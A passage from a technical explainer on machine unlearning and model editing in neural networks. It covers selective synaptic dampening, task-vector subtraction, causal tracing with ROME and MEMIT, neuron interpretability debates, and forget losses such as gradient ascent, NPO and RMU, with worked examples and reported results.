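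SSD did worse at forgetting part of a class. In a version of the dataset that groups the 100 classes into 20, babies belong to the class "people". A network retrained without pictures of babies still classified 80.0% of them correctly, because it had trained on other pictures of people. After SSD, the network classified only 8.9% correctly. A gap this large can reveal what a developer tried to delete, which researchers call the Streisand effect.

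Foster and colleagues did not test how quickly their networks relearned a class, so the main evidence that SSD erased the class is low accuracy and a failed membership attack. Xu and colleagues stress that changing a model's parameters does not by itself prove removal.

### Sensitivity to the threshold

Foster and colleagues tuned SSD on two classes and reused the settings for others, with mixed results. Removing the class "baby" from the CIFAR-100 network at a threshold of $\alpha=10$ cut accuracy on the other classes from 76.4% to 44.1%. Raising the threshold to 20 restored that accuracy to 73.0% and still removed the class completely. A larger network forgot too little of a different class, recognising 37% of lamps even at $\alpha=5$.

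Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, measured the usable range for the same rocket images in two tasks. The range was about 10 to 80 when rockets were their own class, and about 5 to 25 when they were part of a broader class. The value of $\lambda$ hardly mattered unless it was zero, so they fixed it at 1.

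Their version sets the threshold automatically. It ranks the weights by relative importance to the forget set and places the threshold at percentile

$$p=100-\log\left(1+100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right),$$

where $|D_f|/|D|$ is the forget set's share of the training data. If the logarithm is natural, forgetting 1% of the data selects about 0.7% of the weights, and forgetting 10% selects about 2.4%. The number of selected weights grows slowly because similar examples are likely to share specialised weights. On a task that predicted delivery delays, this version corrected the effects of wrong labels better than fine-tuning on the clean data did. But the formula depends on the size of the forget set and takes no direct account of how much the target has in common with everything else.

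SSD's results also depend on which trained network it starts from. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 networks for each task, differing only in random seed, and applied several unlearning methods to each. When the target was a whole class, accuracy on the retained classes after SSD had a standard deviation of roughly 11 percentage points across networks, compared with about 0.2 points for a method that fine-tunes on random labels. Earlier tests of SSD had typically used a single trained network, so their results may have been better or worse than SSD's typical performance.

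Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in SSD's published code. It used the batched version of the Fisher information, which biased the importance scores and made them change when the data was shuffled. With the correct formula, SSD gave the same result every time on a given network. Across networks, however, the standard deviation was still about 10 points for the retained classes, and it rose from less than 1 point to about 21 for the forgotten class. Lanyon and colleagues had kept the old threshold, which may not suit the corrected scores. SSD's developers later produced a variant called LFSSD, whose retained accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point with the corrected formula.

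SSD can be applied to language models by computing the importance scores from the loss on text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes a search over thresholds from 0.1 to 5, most of them lower than those used for images. A threshold below 1 lets SSD shrink weights that matter more to the retained text than to the target. If language models need such low thresholds, they may have few weights specialised enough for the method to work as intended.

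### Subtracting a task vector

SSD gives no direction in which to move a weight, but fine-tuning does. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, made a model worse at a task by first making it better. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and called the resulting change in the weights a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\lambda\tau.$$

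If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, subtracting the task vector from the original weight with $\lambda=1$ gives 0.44. The developer tries several values of $\lambda$ on held-out data and keeps the best. Only the fine-tuned copy needs training, so testing another value requires only a subtraction and an evaluation.

In the best-known test, researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model reduced the share to 0.8%. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. A random vector of the same size changed neither of the original model's figures, so the effect depended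 on the vector's direction.

Gradient ascent on the toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs but raised the perplexity above $10^{10}$, a level at which the model can no longer produce sensible text. Task vectors are probably safer because fine-tuning slows down as the model fits the toxic data, which limits the size of the vector, whereas gradient ascent has no such limit.

Subtracting task vectors also worked on image classifiers. On the largest of three models, it reduced average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size had the same effect on ImageNet accuracy but reduced target accuracy only to 60.9%.

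*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* attributes such results to "weight disentanglement", in which different directions in weight space control separate parts of a model's behaviour. Pretraining produces this property. Subtraction should therefore damage the retained abilities more when they share directions with the target behaviour.

Results on a newer model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, point to such sharing. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) reported in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* that plain subtraction reduced the model's toxicity score from 51.4 to 17.3 on one test, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another, ToxiGen. Average performance on four tests of reasoning and general knowledge fell from 35.9 to 31.5.

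Damirchi and colleagues argued that a toxic task vector also contains changes unrelated to toxicity, such as those that any fine-tuning on text would cause. To find these, they compared the vector with task vectors from seven unrelated models, fine-tuned on material such as physics books and general instructions. They removed the directions the vectors shared and subtracted only what remained. The ToxiGen score fell to 32.1 and the other toxicity score to 5.9, while average performance on the four general tests stayed above 34. Results improved when they used more of the unrelated models to identify the shared directions.

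### A separate scale for every weight

A single value of $\lambda$ scales the whole vector, even though some weights matter more to the retained abilities than others. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave every weight its own scale. If $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are the gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets, the scale for weight $i$ is

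$$w_i=\frac{|g_{f,i}|}{|g_{f,i}|+|g_{r,i}|}.$$

PerTA subtracts $w_i\tau_i$ from each weight, where $\tau_i$ is the task vector's entry for that weight. A second version squares the gradients, as the Fisher information does. If the forget gradient is three times as large as the retain gradient, the first version subtracts 75% of the entry and the second subtracts 90%. Unlike SSD, PerTA has no threshold at which the treatment of a weight changes abruptly.

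The researchers tested it on TOFU's invented authors, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The table averages results from forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value from a test comparing the model with a retrained one, so zero is ideal. The last two columns measure how much of the memorised text the model can still reproduce.

| Model | Forget quality | General utility | Forget-set text | Retain-set text |
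|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.81 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| Plain task vector | −6.17 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| PerTA, absolute gradients | −0.69 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −0.87 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

PerTA came much closer to the retrained model than plain subtraction did. It also beat four methods that train the model to forget, none of which scored above −3.5 on forget quality or 0.493 on utility. But even the better version of PerTA kept only about half of the retrained model's memory of the other authors. In a model with 3 billion weights, it kept about two thirds.

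The test also suits task vectors unusually well because Cai and colleagues still had the model from before it learned about the authors. They could fine-tune that model on the forget set alone, so the vector closely resembled the change they wanted to undo. No such earlier version exists for facts that a model learned during its original training.

### Masks and random controls

A mask combines the selection of weights with ordinary training. It assigns each weight a number $m_i$, which is 1 if the weight may change and 0 if it must stay fixed. Each training step then becomes

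$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i\frac{\partial L_u}{\partial\theta_i},$$

where $L_u$ is any unlearning loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Masked-out weights keep their exact values, whereas an EWC penalty lets every weight move a little. The selected weights move in a direction that the loss determines, so they don't simply shrink towards zero as in SSD. *SalUn* (2023) uses gradients to select the weights, in both image classifiers and image generators.

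The simplest gradient-based mask selects the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. In the three-weight example, it would start with the third weight, which matters most for performance on the rest of the data. A mask based on SSD's ratio would start with the first weight. A mask that ignores the retained data therefore needs to be combined with something that protects performance on that data, such as a loss term computed on a retain set.

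Freezing most of a network limits the damage whichever weights are frozen, so a good result with a mask does not show that the mask selected the right weights. A fair control would train a random set of weights of the same size, drawn from the same layers, with a step size tuned separately for that set.

As a related control, Cai and colleagues replaced PerTA's scales with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the results varied widely from run to run. Shrinking the whole task vector by one constant worked reasonably well, but only with the right constant, and small changes to it made a large difference. PerTA did better than both. The gradient-based scales therefore carry useful information about individual weights, but part of the improvement over plain subtraction comes from subtracting less. Ilharco and colleagues' random vectors were a different test because they changed the direction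 of the update, not the choice of weights.

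## Finding and editing the components that hold a fact

A gradient-based mask selects weights by a score but doesn't show what those weights do. Some researchers instead work out how a language model recalls one fact, then edit the few components that seem to hold it.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The model has dozens of layers, and each layer adds two terms to the hidden state:

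$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $i$ is the token's position and $l$ is the layer. The attention term, $a$, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other term, $m$, comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Because layers only add to the hidden state, whatever an early layer contributes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

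Inside the MLP, a first matrix and a non-linear function turn the hidden state into a vector $k$ of thousands of activations, one per neuron. A second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the MLP's output, $m = Wk$. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector, its column of $W$, multiplied by its activation.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact, such as when it should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

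1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens that name the Space Needle. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs is the indirect effect of that hidden state. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the model carries the information. The noise is strong, and in an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), it cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

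Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States near the output also had large effects, as expected, but such a strong effect so early in the sentence was a surprise. At that early site, restoring an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contribution recovered only 1.6.

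The researchers also froze the MLPs at their noisy values and repeated the test. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers then stopped helping, so those states must work through the MLPs above them. From this they inferred that the middle MLPs add memorised properties of the subject when they process the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

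### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test the idea, Meng and colleagues changed single facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats $W$ as a store of key-value pairs. The key is the pattern of activations that a subject produces, and the value is the output that $W$ returns for that key. ROME changes a fact by giving an existing key a new value.

To find the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, ROME puts the name after each of 50 short random texts, records the activations at the last token of the name, and averages them.

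It then uses gradient descent, with the weights fixed, to search for a value $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked for the tower's location. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit does not also change what the model says the Space Needle is.

The last step changes $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

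$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys the model produces on Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

This has the same form as the minimum-cost update for forgetting, with $C$ in place of the Fisher matrix. Suppose an MLP has two neurons, $C$ has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $k_*=(1,1)$. To raise one entry of the output by 1, ROME increases the two weights by about 0.01 and 0.99. It barely changes the first weight because ordinary text activates that neuron strongly. The total squared change in the output over ordinary keys is about 0.1, compared with 2.5 if both weights rose by 0.5. Because ROME edits only one matrix in one layer, it can use a full $C$ that includes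 interactions between neurons, which is an advantage over EWC.

On 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after editing with ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so a high score on the edited question is poor evidence that tracing found the components that hold the fact.

### Thousands of facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended ROME to large batches of facts. The new method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. In each layer it applies an update that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives in this form, with the symbols renamed:

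$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the facts to change, and those of $V_1$ are their new values.

MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones without forcing any of them to fit exactly. For a single fact, it moves the output a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the way to its target, where $q=k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. In the two-neuron example $q$ is 10.1, so the output moves 91% of the way. Developers multiply $C$ by a constant that works much like $\lambda$ in EWC, since a larger value protects old knowledge and weakens the edit. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used a constant of 15,000 and edited the third through eighth layers. Making 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

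*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective and differ mainly in that ROME requires an exact fit to the new facts. The paper also introduced a version that fits up to 10,000 facts exactly in one batch. It performed much like MEMIT, so requiring an exact fit seems to matter little.

Both methods look up a fact by its subject, so MEMIT has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which has a different subject and therefore a different key. A developer who edits only the first leaves the second in place. Peleg and colleagues found the same weakness in an unlearning method when they asked reversed questions about the Challenger disaster.

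### Tracing does not predict where edits work

ROME edits a layer chosen by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's trace is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right.

For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to edit the fact at each one. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

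The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 16 to 20, but edits in the usual range still changed them easily.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation that the choice of layer explains may therefore come from ROME's failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success, including scores on paraphrased prompts.

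They also tried four other editing problems, one of which was erasing a fact. Tracing was related to editing success in only one of them, which they designed to resemble tracing by requiring the edit to bring back the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Even in that problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

One explanation is that every layer of a transformer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" at layer 6 can outweigh a signal for "Seattle" from layer 17. The edit then changes the answer but leaves the old fact in the weights. That is harmless when the aim is to correct the answer, but when the aim is to remove the fact, the edit has only suppressed it.

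### Editing the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accepted the criticism of causal tracing but concluded that edits should instead target the layers that look up a fact. They argued that tracing favours components with a large effect on the output, many of which only extract and format an answer that earlier layers have already looked up. Editing those components can look precise but leave the knowledge in the hidden state, where a different kind of question can still elicit it.

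To find the lookup stage, the researchers used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each athlete's sport from the hidden states at a given layer. The probe's accuracy climbs steeply over the layers that add this information, so the researchers took the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

Guo and colleagues used path patching for general facts, because these do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. Path patching corrupts a single connection between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They used it first to find the components that write the answer directly, then to find the MLPs that supply those components with information.

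The editing step was ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to the selected components. The loss had terms for the new answer, correct answers to other questions, and good predictions on general text. The researchers changed 16 or 64 facts at a time in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In another task, they took all the athletes in one sport and changed their sport to golf. They compared editing the lookup MLPs with editing components chosen by causal tracing, editing random selections of the same size, and training the whole model. The random selections serve as a control, which many studies of weight masks lack.

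Edits guided by tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which supports Hase and colleagues. Edits to the lookup MLPs lasted better. Models edited this way were the least likely to give the old answer when the researchers made the questions multiple choice. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the original answers to half of the changed facts and tested it on the other half. Models with edited lookup MLPs recovered the old answers slowly or not at all. Probes also showed that their hidden states had shifted further toward the new answer than after other edits.

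Hase and colleagues measured whether a new answer appears after an edit, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the old one can return. An edit at almost any layer can pass the first test and still fail the second, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that the choice of layer matters and that causal tracing is a bad way to choose it.

It is less certain that the lookup method will extend to larger targets, because it needs manual analysis for each kind of fact and the tests covered short facts with one-word answers. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who tried to unlearn knowledge by changing the MLPs where traces of it remained, but found no practical way to remove those traces.

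### Edits that avoid what the model must keep

ROME and MEMIT keep the disturbance to other keys small, but not at zero. *AlphaEdit* (2024) aims for zero by restricting the direction of the edit. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the knowledge to keep. If an update satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

$$(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and the layer's output for every one of those keys stays exactly the same. The directions that no key in $K_0$ uses form the null space. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projection matrix, which deletes every part of it that lies outside the null space.

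Real text uses almost every direction a little, so in practice AlphaEdit has to treat weakly used directions as unused. In the two-neuron example, it could treat the 0.1 as zero and change only the second neuron's weight, by 1. The disturbance is then 0.1, almost the same as ROME's. But if the Space Needle's key were $(1,0)$, AlphaEdit could not make the edit, while ROME would make it and damage other facts. CurvDelta has the same limit. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys, just as a retain set protects only what it samples.

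Small disturbances matter because they build up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports tests of sequential edits, including up to 2,000 facts edited in GPT-J with MEMIT. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and its answers about neighbouring facts got worse. Eventually it collapsed, and with ROME a single bad edit could cause the collapse. MEMIT's gradual phase lasted much longer, although some of its edits failed even before the collapse.

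A likely reason is that $C$ describes the original model. It doesn't include the facts that earlier edits inserted, and changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next. EWC's Fisher values go out of date in a similar way. Deletion requests usually arrive one at a time over months or years, so a developer would do better to collect them and edit in batches.

### Editing as a way to unlearn

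Editing replaces one answer with another, so a developer who wants to remove a fact must choose a replacement, such as a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compares five editing methods with four unlearning methods on this task. Some of the tests used real-world facts that Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, had learned in pretraining.

ROME and MEMIT sometimes left the model unusable, as did two of the unlearning methods, including gradient ascent. Other editing methods did better, often ranking in the top two for both forgetting and retention. Editing tended to do better on knowledge from pretraining, while the basic unlearning methods did better on facts from fine-tuning. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, so editing is more relevant to real requests than its results on invented authors suggest. However, the rankings are based on model outputs, so they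 don't distinguish a deleted fact from one that is still stored but outweighed by the edit.

An edit meant to hide a fact can also reveal information about it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the edited matrix that can reveal which layer was edited and what type of fact was changed. Anyone who downloads the model could use this pattern to help locate the hidden fact.

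### Whether single neurons have single jobs

All of these methods change whole matrices or layers. Removal could be far more precise if each neuron had a single function that engineers could identify. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the hope that engineers could one day switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception.

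For years most researchers thought this unlikely. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped promote that explanation, rejected it on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His best-known example is a neuron in an old image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects a V shape common to both. He thinks most other cases come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role extends from one thing to related things. One language neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain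 "iy".

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained, according to figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the two figures measure different things.

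Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does, with no way to guarantee they have found the rest.

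Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a more moderate case in Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a newer Qwen model and concluded that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main MLP layers on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on a few strong activations. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

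Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view using a different measurement in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the hidden state, as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not settle Nanda's objection, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions.

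The results on facts are the most relevant to removal. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. By most definitions this neuron has a single function, but switching it off to make the model forget the password-cracking tool would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

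Even if Cammarata is right, engineers could not remove a target precisely just by deleting the right neurons. But before editing the network, they could list the neurons that the target uses, see what else those neurons do, and choose a gentler change, such as altering the weights that activate the "John" neuron when the text is about passwords. They could also check an unlearned model for neurons that still supply the target, as Shone and Dunlap do in a companion study.

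If Nanda is right, such a list would always be incomplete, and an edit could miss part of the target or damage abilities that nobody thought to test. An incomplete description can be good enough for monitoring a model, where recognising some warning signs is useful. A claim that a fact has been removed is harder to support, because it requires that no other neurons can supply the fact. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that over the past year it has shifted from breaking models down into fully understood components towards detecting misbehaviour and tracing its causes.

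## Training language models to forget with opposing losses

A developer who does not know which neurons supply a fact can leave the search to gradient descent. Most unlearning methods for language models do this. They fine-tune the whole model, or a few of its layers, on two losses that pull in opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=L_f(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss, $L_f$, falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss, $L_r$, rises when the model's behaviour on the retain set changes, and $\lambda$ scales this loss. Xu and colleagues include an optional third term that penalises any change to the original weights, and an EWC penalty could serve as this term.

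### What the retain weight does

If training converges, it converges to a point where the two gradients cancel, so that $\nabla L_f=-\lambda\nabla L_r$. A larger $\lambda$ moves that point closer to the original model.

At the start, though, $\lambda$ has almost no influence. The original model already does well on the retain set, so the gradient of the retain loss is close to zero, and it is exactly zero for losses that compare the current model with the original. The first steps therefore follow the forget loss almost entirely, and the retain loss counteracts it only once the model has changed. The early behaviour of the forget loss is therefore very important.

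Giving the retain loss more weight can improve forgetting, up to a point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied this weight from 0 to 5 while making a model forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors. General performance rose throughout, but the model resembled one retrained without those authors most closely at a weight of about 2. The researchers conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while the forget loss changes its content, so the model gives a wrong name in a well-formed sentence, much as a model never trained on that author would. Forgetting more of the data required a larger weight, and they used 5 for half of the invented authors and 12 for 90% of them.

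*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) replaces the fixed weight with a constraint. The developer chooses how much the model's performance on the retain set may drop, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training to stay within that limit.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimises

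$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where the average runs over the forget set. This loss has no lower bound. Every tenfold drop in the probability lowers it by another 2.3, whether the drop is from 0.9 to 0.09 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion.

The gradient also grows as forgetting succeeds, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit has magnitude $1-p$. This is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.999 when $p$ has fallen to 0.001.

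Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU tests, general performance soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. The model briefly became more like the retrained one, then much less like it, because a retrained model still writes sentences. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent worked best after six steps, with or without a retain loss. A developer could stop training at the best step, but that step varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

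In GradDiff, the ordinary training loss on the retain set slows the damage, but the forget loss still has no minimum at which training would stop.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, adapts a common way of training assistants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and leaves out the preferred ones:

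$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. As the answer becomes less likely, the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

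$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}}.$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors.

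Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argued that NPO should not measure progress against the original model. Their variant, SimNPO, drops $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and divides the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$. With its optional margin set to zero, the weight becomes

$$w'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\,\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta^{\,\beta/|y|}}.$$

The table shows the weights for two one-token answers, with $\beta=1$. The original model had memorised one answer well (probability 0.8) and the other poorly (probability 0.08).

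| Answer | Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well memorised, at the start | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Well memorised, later | 0.008 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Poorly memorised, at the start | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Poorly memorised, later | 0.008 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.016 |

When the well-memorised answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold, its NPO weight is a fiftieth of its initial value. The weight multiplies a slope that has risen from 0.2 to 0.99, so the push falls only to about a tenth of what it was. The weight falls less when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta=0.1$, it would still be 0.77 after the same drop, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

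The NPO column shows both of Fan and colleagues' objections. At the start the weight is 1 for every answer, so NPO's first steps match those of gradient ascent, and general performance fell more in the early rounds of training than it did with SimNPO. Later, when both answers have the same probability of 0.008, NPO gives nine times as much weight to the poorly memorised one, which needed less forgetting, while SimNPO weights the two equally.

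SimNPO also gives long answers less weight, since Fan and colleagues found them easier to forget. After NPO, a statistical test comparing the model with a retrained one gave a p-value of 0.81 on the longer half of the forget set and 0.58 on the shorter half. Over the whole set, the p-value was 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO. These differences are weaker evidence than they look, because a p-value well above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. On real historical facts, NPO did better than SimNPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one rewording of the question still brought out the answer for 32% of the facts after SimNPO, compared with 6% after NPO.

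### Representation misdirection

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's hidden states instead of its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced it for removing hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Before training, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The two losses are

$$L_f=\mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right],\qquad L_r=\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

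where $h_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same state in the original model, $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $c$ is a scaling constant. On hazardous text, the first loss drives every hidden state towards the same point, $c\,u$. On ordinary text, the second keeps the hidden states where they were.

Each training step takes one passage from each set, runs both through the network as far as the chosen layer, and updates only the weights of that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. To remove two subjects, the developer alternates between them.

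Unlike gradient ascent, RMU pushes activations toward a fixed target, where its forget loss is zero. The target activations are large and carry no information about the question, so later layers have little they can use to answer it. The model tends to answer hazardous questions with gibberish.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of vector. In their version, the target is the original hidden state plus $c\,u$. A single fixed direction keeps the pushes from averaging out. If the developer drew a new random direction at every step, the directions would be nearly at right angles to one another, and the hidden states would end up about where they began.

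Dang and colleagues replaced the random $u$ with the direction of a simple classifier, which they trained to distinguish true from false answers by their hidden states. In Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions from 54.4% to 28.2%, while a random vector lowered it to 25.6%. The classifier's direction also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, whereas the random vector left it about the same.

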